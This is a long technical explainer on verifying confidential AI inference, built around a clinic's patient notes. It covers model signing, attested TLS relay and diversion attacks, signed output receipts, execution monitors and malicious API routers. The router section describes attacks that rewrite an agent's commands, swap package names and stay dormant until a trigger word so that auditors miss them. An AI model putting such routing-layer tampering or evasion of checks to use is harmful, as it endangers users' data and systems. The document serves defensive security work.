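A hash identifies a set of weights, but model signing is needed to show who made them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which the publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer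 from another without invalidating any signature. NVIDIA uses this format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalog.

A valid signature doesn't show which model ran, because the publisher of the clinic's model probably also signed the 8-billion-parameter version and last year's version. An operator can substitute either one and still present the publisher's genuine signature. The clinic therefore has to find the exact model's hash in the signed list and match it to the hash in the attestation report. Microsoft similarly notes that approved software can load a poisoned model and that an approved model can run on a compromised machine.

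The two hashes may differ even when the weights are the same, because Tinfoil hashes a disk image and the OpenSSF format hashes separate files. An auditor can connect the two hashes by checking the publisher's signature on the files, packing those files with Modelwrap, and comparing the resulting root hash with the one in the report.

The publisher's signature also stops covering the weights once they are changed in any way. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) calls for a new signature after every fine-tuning or quantization. If the clinic's provider runs a compressed copy, the clinic has to trust whoever signed that copy.

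### Committing to a patient's note

The chain also has to identify the input without revealing it to everyone who sees the signed statement. A plain hash H(x) doesn't protect an input that is easy to guess. Although x can't be computed from the hash, an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. If the clinic sends only the name of a drug from a list of 2,000, someone who sees the hash can hash all 2,000 names in a fraction of a second and find the match. A long note is no safer if it follows a standard form and the attacker knows everything except whether a test was positive, because there are only two versions to try.

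A commitment adds a salt, a long random value r that the clinic keeps secret:

c = H(r || x)

With a 256-bit salt r, the attacker would also have to guess r from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. In a later dispute, the clinic reveals r and the note x, and anyone can recompute the commitment c. The clinic cannot claim that it sent a different note, because it would need another pair of values with the same hash. The salt has to be new each time, or identical notes would have identical commitments. The attestation nonce can't serve as the salt if outsiders can read it, because they could include it in their guesses.

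Salts also matter when several parties share one signature. *Trusted Model Environment* puts hashes of several parties' queries and answers into a Merkle tree and signs only the root. Each party needs some of its neighbors' hashes to check its own entry, and without salts that party could try to guess the queries and answers behind them.

The program inside the TEE should compute the commitment from the copy of the note in protected memory, since that is the copy the model will read.

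This evidence identifies the note the model received but doesn't establish that the note was accurate. If a clinician left out a penicillin allergy, the incomplete note would still pass verification. Signatures from the source help a little. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by C2PA, an industry group that develops records of where media come from, describes signatures that trace data back to the sensor that produced it. But a badly calibrated sensor also signs its wrong readings. According to Microsoft, content from a known source can still be unsafe for a model to read, for example because it contains hidden instructions.

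### Following the model back to its training data

The hash of the weights can also be the end of a longer chain that starts with the training data. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose running each step of a model's development inside a TEE. The system hashes everything that goes into the step and everything that comes out, signs a record of these hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log. Each record also contains the hash of the records for its inputs. For a model that someone trains and then fine-tunes, a simplified chain looks like this, with D for data, C for code and W for weights:

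t₁ = Sign(H(D₁), H(C₁), H(W₁))

t₂ = Sign(H(t₁), H(W₁), H(D₂), H(C₂), H(W₂))

The clinic compares H(W₂) with the weights in its attestation report and follows t₂ back to t₁. In early tests on small models, the records slowed training by less than 8 percent.

Chantasantitam and colleagues criticize *Atlas* for leaving the GPU out of its trusted computing base and for hashing datasets as whole files. Training programs often leave a large dataset on disk, so an operator could change a record after the system has hashed the file. Hashing each record as the program reads it would catch the change, but an ordinary running hash depends on the order of reading, which is often random.

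Their solution is a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. For example, if the hashes are 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, regardless of the order of the records. To stop an operator from secretly rearranging the data, they hash each record together with its position in the dataset. This added about 24 minutes to a training run of nearly seven hours. The slowdown is proportionally much larger for quick operations, and preparing a small dataset took 379 seconds instead of 236.

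How much a lineage record proves depends on who supplied each part of it:

| Statement | What the clinic relies on |
|---|---|
| These bytes went into the training program | The TEE and the measured program |
| The program read no other data | Someone's audit of the program's source code |
| The starting model came from a named company | That company's own signature or records |
| The data are licensed medical texts without patients' names | The word of whoever described the dataset |

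Spoczynski and colleagues treat the producers of data and models as possible attackers who may misstate what they used. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore adds "as attested by identity A" to every claim. If A is found to have lied, people can stop trusting A, but that does little to help a clinic that has already used the model.

If the producer signs the weights only at publication, an insider could have altered them after training, so the Coalition recommends signing both after training and at publication. Nobody can add hardware-backed records of a training run after it has finished. If the publisher of the clinic's model kept none, the clinic can verify the model's history only from the publisher's signature onward and has only the publisher's own account of what came before.

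## Tying the report to the connection

The clinic can now check the processor, the GPU, the program and the weights. But none of these checks shows that the clinic is connected to the machine that signed the report.

Suppose an attacker controls a server between the clinic and the rented machine. When the clinic asks for a report, the attacker forwards the request to the rented machine and returns the genuine report, which passes every check. The attacker then sends the clinic their own public key. The clinic encrypts the patient's note with that key, and the attacker reads it. To avoid suspicion, the attacker can pass the note on to the rented machine and return the real summary.

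### Putting the server's key in the report data

Most online services encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS. Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation. A TLS 1.3 server uses two kinds of key, and the attacks below exploit the difference between them.

The server proves its identity with a signing key, whose public half is in its certificate. The encryption keys come from a separate Diffie-Hellman key exchange, like the one between the GPU and its driver. Each side picks a new secret number for the connection and sends the other a value computed from it. In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number and sends the remainder after division by 23. If the clinic picks 3, it sends 10. If the server picks 7, it sends 17. The clinic then raises 17 to the power of 3, the server raises 10 to the power of 7, and both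 get a remainder of 14 after division by 23. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees the two values sent cannot feasibly compute the shared result. The server signs the exchanged messages so that the clinic can check that the 17 came from the server.

The usual way to connect the report to the server is to put a hash of the server's public signing key and the clinic's nonce n in the report data:

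report data = H(public signing key || n)

Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI workloads, used this design until 2026. Its developers describe it in *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina). With the clinic as the client, the connection starts like this:

1. The clinic sends a random 64-byte nonce with its opening message.
2. The program in the TEE creates a new signing key pair for this connection.
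3. The program hashes the public key and the nonce together and requests an attestation report with the result in the report data.
4. The program sends the clinic a certificate that contains the public key and the report, and signs the exchanged messages with the private key.
5. The clinic recomputes the hash from the certificate's key and its own nonce, compares it with the report data, and checks the rest of the report.
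6. If everything matches, the clinic sends the note.

An attacker who substitutes their own public key now fails at step 5 because the hash differs. If they present the rented machine's certificate instead, they cannot produce the signature in step 4. The protection lasts as long as the private key stays inside the TEE.

The attestation also has to tie the key's hash to the measurement. In 2023, Edgeless Systems patched a flaw in Constellation, its software for running clusters of confidential machines. According to GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023), the attestation tied the key's hash to a machine's TPM but not to the software the TPM had measured. An insider at the cloud company could have used this flaw to add their own machine to a customer's cluster.

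### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS connection begins with an exchange of messages called the handshake. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) classifies attested TLS by whether the machine signs its report before, during or after the handshake.

| When the machine signs | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | TLS stays unchanged, and one report can serve many connections | The report may describe an earlier state of the machine |
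| During the handshake | The report is fresh and needs no further exchange of messages | The handshake takes longer, and the final encryption keys do not exist yet |
| After the handshake | The report can cover the finished connection, and the machine can send a new one at any time | Software at both ends must hold back data until the check succeeds |

Cocos AI originally used intra-handshake attestation, which takes place during the connection handshake. Supporters of this approach argue that it saves a network round trip. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems measured the delays using the company's product Contrast. The median time from opening a connection to receiving the report was 140 milliseconds with AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 milliseconds with Intel TDX. Verification took another 340 milliseconds with TDX. Opening an ordinary network connection to a neighboring machine took less than 2 milliseconds,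 so saving a round trip hardly matters within a data center, though it would matter more between continents. These were quick preliminary measurements, and Rudy could not explain why TDX was so slow.

Attestation after the handshake has a bigger advantage for a clinic that keeps one connection open all day, because the clinic can ask for a new report without reconnecting.

### Diversion attacks

In a diversion attack, the clinic reaches a genuine TEE running the right software, but on the wrong machine:

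1. The clinic opens a connection to the rented machine, A, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker redirects the connection to machine B, which has a genuine chip and runs the same approved image.
3. B creates a signing key and returns a report that covers this key and the clinic's nonce.
4. The clinic checks the report and finds nothing wrong, because every value in it is true of B.
5. The clinic sends the note to B.

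The note is still safe if B is as well protected as A, but an attacker who has B on a workbench may be able to read its memory with physical equipment.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains why the clinic does not notice. It analyzes Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that attests during it. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client never verifies which server it has reached. One compromised TEE anywhere in the world could therefore endanger every connection that relies on such a protocol.

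### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, the report comes from a machine that is not at the other end of the clinic's connection. If the report data contain only a nonce, forwarding the nonce is enough, as in the opening example. If they also contain the server's public key, the attacker needs a copy of the matching private key:

1. The clinic sends its nonce and its key-exchange value, 10. The attacker intercepts both.
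2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the rented machine, using the clinic's nonce but their own secret number, 6, and therefore the value 8.
3. The rented machine answers with its own value, 17, and a certificate containing its new public key and a genuine report. It now shares the secret 12 with the attacker.
4. The attacker obtains a copy of the machine's private signing key.
5. The attacker picks the secret number 9, which gives the value 11, and sends it to the clinic with the rented machine's certificate. The attacker signs these messages with the copied key.
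6. The clinic finds that the signature, nonce, public key and report are all correct. It computes a shared secret of 20, which the attacker can compute too.

The clinic encrypts the note with keys derived from 20, and the attacker decrypts it. The report data do not expose the attack because they contain only the signing key and the nonce, which are the same whether the clinic received 17 or 11.

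### Seven bindings that failed

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyzes security protocols. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for ways in which an attacker who controls the network could still break a stated rule. The rule here was that the two ends of a connection must agree on its secret. In slightly simplified form:

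for every report e: if a client accepts e on a connection with secret x, and a server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y

In the relay attack above, x is 20 and y is 12, so the attack breaks the rule. The researchers tested the rule at three levels: the shared secret from the key exchange, the keys that protect the rest of the handshake, and the keys that protect data sent afterwards, such as the patient's note. A binding that succeeds at the third level also succeeds at the other two.

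They tested seven possible contents for the report data:

| No. | Report data | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's opening TLS message | Meta's AI service, in its earlier form |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public signing key | |
| 5 | Nos. 2 and 3 | |
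| 6 | Nos. 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| 7 | Nos. 2, 3 and 4 | An early version of the IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks or included the server's half of the key exchange. The team concludes that intra-handshake attestation can reach at most the second level, because the keys for the note depend on messages that the server sends after the report. To reach that level, the team proposes changing one of the handshake's signed messages, but the IETF's working group on attested TLS is not allowed to alter existing TLS messages.

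How serious the result is for designs like Cocos AI's depends on step 4, the theft of the private key. An attacker who can read that key from the TEE's memory can probably read the note there too, and so doesn't need a relay. But the key can also leak when the memory is secure. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that someone may generate the key elsewhere and load it into the TEE, or a copied virtual machine may repeat its random numbers. They also cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. An attacker could guess a key made from such numbers without touching the machine.

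### What has been fixed

The researchers told the developers of Cocos AI about the problem in October 2025. In March 2026 it received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The public record, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), listed no known exploitation that month. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give the following status as of early September 2026:

| Product or draft | Status |
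|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Version 0.9.0 attests after the handshake |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived on July 22 |
| IETF draft on attestation in TLS | Withdrawn by its authors on July 23 |
| Privasys, a maker of attested TLS software | Archived its intra-handshake code for two TLS libraries on September 4 and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on July 29, but the researchers still consider the product vulnerable |
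| Meta's AI service | Still vulnerable, according to the researchers |

Meta's service, Private Processing, runs AI functions for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it without finding the relay attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, that review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

Cocos AI's new version puts a TLS exporter in the report data, as Oina and Miladinovic describe in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. An exporter is a value that both ends of a finished connection can derive from its secrets and that outsiders cannot. Once the handshake is complete, the clinic sends a nonce, and the server computes:

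report data = H(public key || exporter(n))

In the toy attack, the clinic derives its exporter from 20 and the rented machine derives its own from 12. The hashes differ, so the clinic rejects the report even though the attacker holds the signing key.

A good formula does not help if the software fails to check it. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories about its intra-handshake code, each with a score of 9.1. One concerned AMD machines, where the client could accept a report with empty report data.

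### The dispute over the remedy

Sardar and colleagues want developers to abandon intra-handshake attestation. They argue that a report can resist relaying only if it depends on a secret that the two ends share. They add that long connections need attestation after the handshake anyway, so also doing it during the handshake only complicates the software.

Engineers from Intuit, Arm, Linaro and Nokia disagree. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a new intra-handshake design whose report data depend on a hash of both opening messages:

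t = H(client's opening message || server's opening message)

report data = K(t, H(public signing key))

The function K mixes its two inputs. Each side contributes fresh random values to the opening messages, so t is different for every connection. In their view, this resists relaying as well as an exporter does, even though t is not secret.

This design would stop the relay attack traced above, because the clinic's t covers 10 and 11 while the rented machine's t covers 8 and 17. But it works only if the measured program computes t itself. Some services run TLS outside the TEE, which lets a dishonest host ask the TEE to sign any t. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require the TEE to check that the request matches the signing key it holds, but this check does not help if the attacker has copied that key. A shared secret may not help in that case either, since a host that runs the handshake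 also knows the secret. It may therefore matter more to the clinic whether TLS runs inside the measured software. Sardar and colleagues argue that the new design is also vulnerable, and Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs formal validation.

The security company Anjuna blames the failure on one way of using attestation, not on attestation itself. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. This resembles the key release described earlier, and Anjuna sells products built on the idea. Van Lare is right that the attacks leave the hardware's signatures intact, but he goes too far in claiming that the method makes diversion impossible. Machine B in the diversion attack is genuine and runs approved software, so it would pass attestation and receive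 the secret unless the key service also checked which machine it was.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes keeping the server's certificate in the report data and adding proof of which organization manages the machine. It assumes that a signing key can leave an attested TEE only through a physical attack, which a trustworthy organization guarding the machine would prevent. Both diversion and relaying would then fail. This is a good answer to diversion but a weaker one to relaying, because it leaves out software bugs and badly generated keys, which an attacker can exploit remotely.

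### TLSLatch

Exporters have a practical drawback. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*, a post on the forum of the research group Flashbots, notes that many HTTPS programs cannot compute them without modification. TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, avoids changing the application or its TLS library. Its report data depend on Y, the server's key-exchange value for the current connection:

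report data = H("server", type of key exchange, Y)

A small program in the confidential virtual machine watches for outgoing handshake messages and attests Y only if it belongs to an active connection on that machine. On the clinic's computer, another program sends the opening message and holds back everything after it. It computes the same hash from the Y that the clinic received and releases the held data only if the report matches. It then stops handling the connection's traffic.

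In the toy attack, the clinic received 11 but the rented machine can attest only 17. The numbers don't match, so the clinic doesn't send the note. A copied signing key does not help the attacker, who would need the secret number behind 17. The server picks a new secret number for every connection.

TLSLatch added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request, depending on the client's operating system. It increased the total time of a 64-megabyte transfer by 0.4 to 4.6 percent. The delay stayed at about 4 milliseconds even with a network round trip of 100 milliseconds, because the server prepares its report during the handshake.

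These figures come from servers with Hygon processors, which produced a report in about 3.4 milliseconds. On hardware as slow as the TDX machine that Rudy tested, the delay would be far longer. Signing one report per connection also limits how many connections a server can accept. With 64 simultaneous requests, TLSLatch completed 271 per second. A batch mode that covers many connections with one report completed 2,894 per second, or 94 percent of the rate without attestation. But batch mode sends the data first and confirms the connections several seconds later, so it is unsuitable for patients' notes.

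The written security proof for TLSLatch depends on the measured kernel, the TLS library and the watching program all behaving correctly. It covers only full handshakes, so the clinic would have to turn off the TLS features that resume an old connection or send data early.

### Choosing a binding

| What the attacker can do | What the builder should use |
|---|---|
| Intercept and change network traffic | The server's public key and a nonce in the report data |
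| Copy or guess the server's signing key | An exporter after the handshake, or the server's current key-exchange value, as in TLSLatch |
| Redirect the clinic to their own genuine TEE | An ordinary certificate for the provider's name as well as attestation |
| Redirect the clinic while also controlling the provider's name and certificate | A check of which machine signed the report, or who owns it |
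| Read the connection's secrets inside the attested machine | No binding helps |

The difference between the two kinds of redirection matters because the clinic distrusts the operator as well as outsiders. A certificate authority confirms that a server belongs to whoever controls a domain name. This stops outsiders from redirecting the connection, but a dishonest operator can get a valid certificate for a machine whose memory it can read.

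A provider with many kinds of customers can support two bindings at once. The Flashbots post suggests splitting the 64 bytes of report data into a 32-byte hash of the certificate's key and a 32-byte exporter. Simple clients check only the key, which they can recognize on later connections without waiting for a new report. The clinic should check both halves because it sends medical records, and even a one-second delay is short compared with the time a clinician takes to read the summary. Its software should send the note only after the check succeeds and request a new report at regular intervals.

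All of this assumes that the clinic's TLS connection ends inside the attested machine. If the service decrypts traffic at a gateway first, as many do, the clinic needs a second layer of encryption that only the attested machine can remove.

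## Proving that one run produced one output

The clinic has checked the rented machine and has an encrypted connection that ends inside it. Suppose an hour later a stranger sends the same machine a request that exploits a bug in the inference library. The stranger's code now runs inside the TEE, next to the model, and can change the summary the clinic receives. If the clinic asks for a new attestation report, it gets the same measurements as before, because they describe the software the machine started with.

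Chantasantitam and colleagues point to recently disclosed bugs of this kind in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads a model from it. An attacker who gets in can alter the summary or the weights, but can also target the model router, which picks a model for each request on a machine with several models. Researchers have manipulated such routers without changing any model or code.

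### A receipt for one answer

The clinic first needs a receipt, a signed record that ties one output to its input, model and code. When the serving program starts, it creates a signing key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key into the report data. It then signs a statement about each answer with the private key:

receipt = Sign(c, H(y), H(W), H(S), n)

Here c is the salted commitment to the patient's note, y the summary, W the weights, S the settings and n a nonce for this request. The attestation report vouches for the key and identifies the code that uses it. Each field rules out a different substitution:

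| Field | What the clinic compares it with | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Input commitment c | Its own note and salt | Another patient's note, or this note with a line removed |
| Output hash H(y) | The summary it received | Someone editing the summary on the way back |
| Weights hash H(W) | The hash of the published model | A smaller model, or last year's version |
| Settings hash H(S) | The settings it agreed to | An undisclosed instruction in the system prompt |
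| Nonce n | The nonce it sent | A stored answer to an earlier request |
| Signature | The public key in the attestation report | A receipt made outside the TEE |

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested several of these substitutions on a simpler record that a TPM signed directly. The verifier accepted the genuine record and rejected a changed model measurement, a replayed record and a forged outcome. The TPM was a software emulator and the model measurement was a stand-in value, so the experiment tests the logic of the receipt but not the security of any hardware.

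A service may also convert the input before the model reads it, such as from a PDF to plain text. The design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) records separate hashes of the original document, the converted version, and the full model input, including the instructions. It also adds a timestamp from an outside authority. If the conversion lost a page of the patient's note, an auditor could repeat the conversion and find the error.

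A receipt shows that a particular answer came with a particular attested state, and it stays valid when the model samples its words at random. But Sokolov points out that a third party cannot then rerun the model and expect the same text. Checking by recomputation also requires the state of the random number generator and a fixed order of arithmetic.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

Many services send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. A receipt for the whole text then has to reveal missing or reordered pieces. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, a proposed extension for existing model services, uses a chain of hashes that starts from the request. With the toy hash from the transparency log (multiply the left value by 7, add the right value, keep the last two digits), let the request's commitment be 58 and the hashes of three pieces 14, 62 and 09:

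7 × 58 + 14 = 420, which gives 20

7 × 20 + 62 = 202, which gives 02

7 × 2 + 9 = 23, which gives 23

The receipt contains 23. If someone cuts off the last piece, which might hold the most dangerous drug interaction, the clinic's own calculation ends at 02 instead. If someone swaps the last two pieces, it ends at 05. In the real protocol, each piece's hash also covers its position.

The service can also sign intermediate values, which lets the clinic's software distinguish an answer that broke off after a verified beginning from one it could not verify any part of.

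### When one report covers many receipts

Getting a hardware report for every answer would be slow. At the 1,020 milliseconds that Markus Rudy measured for Intel TDX, 400 notes a day would add almost seven minutes of waiting. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a system for monitoring AI agents inside TEEs, uses one hardware report to certify a signing key that the TEE creates at start-up. Each later record needs only a signature in memory. Duddu, Caulfield and He report that attestation adds less than 1 percent overhead.

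One report can cover many receipts as long as the private key stays inside the TEE and the facts in the report still hold. A restart creates a new key, so it requires a new report. If the program can load a different model without restarting, each receipt needs its own hash of the weights. The clinic should also insist on a new key at regular intervals, because someone who had copied the old key could keep signing receipts with it even after a new report on that key.

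Receipts already work for large models in research prototypes. PAL\*M, an earlier system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, puts measurements of the operation, its inputs and outputs, and the GPU's attestation token into an Intel TDX report. On an H100, this added less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations. However, *Beyond Training* found no vendor selling a per-output certificate covering the input, weights and TEE configuration. The closest products it found were signatures Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning.

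### Three conditions for proof of execution

A receipt still depends on the measured program running correctly. When the model finishes, the program hashes whatever is in the output buffer, the area of memory that holds the answer. If the stranger's code has already overwritten the buffer, the program signs a hash of the false summary, and every check in the table succeeds.

Proof of execution is meant to prevent this. It has three conditions:

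1. The machine has the named operation installed.
2. The operation ran to completion in response to this request.
3. Nothing except that run wrote the output.

Ordinary attestation covers only the first. To establish the other two, a trusted component must detect when the operation starts and ends, monitor every write to the output, and keep a record that no other software can change.

Researchers first built such components for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, often by adding hardware. Building them for servers is harder because the TEE's boundary encloses the whole virtual machine, so using it to separate operations would require one virtual machine per operation. Some processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into compartments, but each manufacturer does it differently. A compartment's attestation also identifies only the code inside it, not which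 code wrote a given output.

### How EVOLVE watches a run

EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, provides proof of execution in software. It changes the program so that the program has to ask a monitor before it writes to most of its memory. The monitor is part of the virtual firmware, the first code to run in the virtual machine, so the launch measurement covers it. The prototype uses Intel TDX and works like this:

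1. Before deployment, a compiler add-on replaces memory writes with calls to the monitor. It leaves out writes to local variables, which are in a separate area of memory. It also redirects indirect calls, which jump to an address that the program works out while running.
2. At launch, the TDX module measures the firmware and the monitor, and the firmware measures the modified program.
3. The client sends its choice of model, an input and a nonce.
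4. The monitor stores the input and allows only the chosen model's code to write the output. If several models share a library, the monitor assigns the library to the chosen model for this run.
5. While the model runs, the monitor checks each redirected write and call.
6. When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the output, the nonce and a status record into the report data and requests a TDX report.
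7. The client checks the report's signature, measurements and nonce, and then the status record.

The status record has four flags. Two start at 0; one changes to 1 when the model begins, and the second when it finishes. The remaining two start at 1 and change to 0 if the monitor detects a forbidden write or a forbidden call. The client accepts the output only if all four are 1.

To decide whether a write is allowed, the monitor compares addresses. Suppose the output occupies addresses 100 to 119 and the status record 120 to 129. The large model's code is at 200 to 299, the small model's at 300 to 399 and the shared library at 400 to 499. The clinic has asked for the large model:

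| Address of the code that writes | Address it writes to | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 245, large model | 105, output | Allows the write |
| 450, shared library | 105, output | Allows the write, because the library is assigned to the large model |
| 312, small model | 105, output | Sets the write flag to 0 |
| 245, large model | 122, status record | Blocks the write and sets the write flag to 0 |

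The paper is inconsistent about the third row. In the main text, the monitor blocks the write, but in the appendix the write goes ahead. The client rejects the output in both cases because of the flag.

Machine-checked proofs cover the monitor's basic checks, such as the address comparison, but not the whole monitor. The design also relies on processor features that keep code read-only and protect return addresses, because the monitor uses the return address to identify which code is writing.

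The rules leave some tampering undetected. They protect the input, the output, the monitor and the status record, but they don't cover writes to a model's weights. A program that keeps its weights in writable memory would need a further rule. A bug in the shared library is also a problem, because the monitor attributes everything the library writes during the run to the chosen model.

### What EVOLVE costs and how far it is from a large model

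On average, EVOLVE increased the time per request to 1.07 times the original for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times, but no delay exceeded 1.9 milliseconds.

These averages include a fixed 0.02 milliseconds for requesting the report, which makes the slowdown look smaller for very fast models. The models' own running time rose to between 1.5 and 2.78 times the original for most decision trees, and to as much as 6.95 times for one neural network. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so a million writes would add half a second. Networks that do a lot of arithmetic between writes slowed down least, by 19 to 31 percent.

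The largest neural network in the tests took up 8.35 megabytes. The clinic's model, at 140 gigabytes, is almost 17,000 times as large, but the operating system and the GPU are bigger obstacles than size. EVOLVE's programs run directly on the virtual firmware, without an operating system. NVIDIA's drivers need a kernel, and a kernel can rearrange memory, so fixed address ranges would no longer separate one model from another. The GPU also writes to its own memory, and the modified CPU code cannot track those writes. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest language models that run entirely on the CPU as a more achievable next step.

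For now, the clinic can get a receipt for its summary but not a proof of execution. It can reduce the risk by asking for a virtual machine with only one model and no model router. An intruder then couldn't redirect the request to a smaller model already on the machine, but could still alter the output.

### Proofs from small devices

Proof of execution is further along on small devices than on servers. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) provides it for a microcontroller, such as one that might analyze a patient's heart signal at home. The device's processor has a secure area for keys and trusted code, and a normal area for everything else. If the model ran in the secure area, a bug in the large inference library could expose the keys.

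VECODI keeps the library in the normal area and protects it only when needed. The secure code checks the hash of the program and model and locks their memory. For each request, it turns off interrupts so no other software can run, and unlocks the memory. It then runs the program from its entry point to its end and locks the memory again. Finally, it signs a proof that covers the program, a counter, the model's identity, the request and the output. The program reads the sensor itself, so the proof also covers how the program obtained the data. A verifier therefore does not need to see the raw heart signal.

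| | Result on the test board |
|---|---|
| Time for one inference | 1,161.76 milliseconds |
| Part of that due to the protection | 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07% |
| Additional time to sign the proof | 230.38 milliseconds |
| Trusted code | 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the library ran in the secure area |
| Size of the model | 76 kilobytes |

The 0.07 percent figure excludes the signature, which adds a fifth to the total time. Kiri and colleagues argue that any design that signs its results has this overhead. The device is also unresponsive to anything else for more than a second while the model runs. That may be acceptable for a single-purpose sensor, but a server with many processor cores and customers can't stop all other work for each request, so EVOLVE monitors writes instead. VECODI also doesn't defend against physical attacks such as fault injection, which are a real concern for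 a device in someone's home.

### Routers between the clinic and the model

So far the clinic has connected directly to the machine that runs the model. Many customers instead use an API router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers and handles the billing. It is unrelated to the model router inside a machine. An API router decrypts each request and encrypts it again for the provider, so its operator can read and change everything that passes through it.

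This matters most for agents, models that call tools such as search engines or command lines. Xie and colleagues describe four attacks from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, 2026), a measurement study of malicious routers. A router can rewrite a command that the model sent, or swap the name of a software package for that of a malicious one. It can also hold back either attack until a certain word appears, so that auditors see nothing wrong. Finally, it can search the traffic for passwords. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that no existing mechanism checks whether the command a client receives is the one the model produced. Liu tested three client-side defenses, which block risky commands, screen for unusual responses and keep a log. Attackers can evade all three, according to Xie and colleagues.

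AEGIS, the 851-line relay mentioned earlier, moves the router's handling of readable text into a TEE. A small program on the client's computer checks the relay's measurement, nonce and certificate before releasing the request. The relay then forwards the request and the response unchanged. The operator can choose among approved providers by name, but the addresses behind those names are part of the measured image, so the operator cannot send requests elsewhere.

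All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, but an ordinary router would also add 3.7 of those. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, which can be enough to reconstruct some of a streamed answer. A relay that handles patients' notes should therefore pad the pieces to equal lengths, which the prototype does not do.

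AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest and does not require an attestation report from it. The clinic would know that its note arrived unchanged at a server with the provider's certificate, but not which model processed it.

### What each hop has to check

For the clinic's claim to hold over several hops, each party has to check the next one before handing over readable data:

| Hop | What the sender checks | What can happen without the check |
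|---|---|---|
| Clinic to API router | The router's measurement, nonce and certificate | The operator reads the note and rewrites the answer |
| API router to model service | The service's processor and GPU reports and the hash of the weights | An honest router delivers the note to a smaller model |
| Model service to tool | The tool's certificate and, if it has one, its attestation report | A false drug database feeds wrong interactions to the right model |

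The clinic cannot see the later hops, so it relies on the attested router's code to refuse a model service that fails the check. An auditor has to confirm that the code does this. Xie and colleagues leave attested connections to the next hop for future work.

An unattested hop does little harm if it only carries encrypted data. If it can read the data, confidentiality is lost and no later signature restores it. The clinic can still check that neither the note nor the summary was altered by comparing its own copies with the model service's receipt, which covers both. But the receipt is complete only when the answer ends, and by then an agent may already have run a command from the first few lines. AEGIS protects each piece of the answer as it arrives, which is safer for agents. The advantage of receipts is that the clinic can store them and show them to someone else.

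Receipts across several hops also have to allow for honest changes. A router may add a length limit to the request, and a gateway may add a system prompt, so the hash of what the model reads no longer matches the hash of what the clinic sent. In Guan's protocol, each party that changes a request signs the hashes from before and after:

| Signer | Signed statement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
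| API router | 58 became 71 | Added a length limit |
| Gateway | 71 became 26 | Added a system prompt |
| Model service | 58 became 26, and the answer is 23 | |

The clinic calculates 58 from its own request and follows the statements to 26. If the router's statement is missing, nothing connects 58 with 71, and the router might have replaced the whole note. The clinic's software should reject any answer without a complete chain, because otherwise a dishonest router could remove the receipts.

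A signed statement from an unattested router shows only that its operator vouches for the change. Guan's protocol works without TEEs and does not prove which weights ran or that nobody added a hidden prompt. If every signing key belongs to an attested machine, the clinic also learns which code made each change, and auditors can read that code.

### Adding an agent's tools

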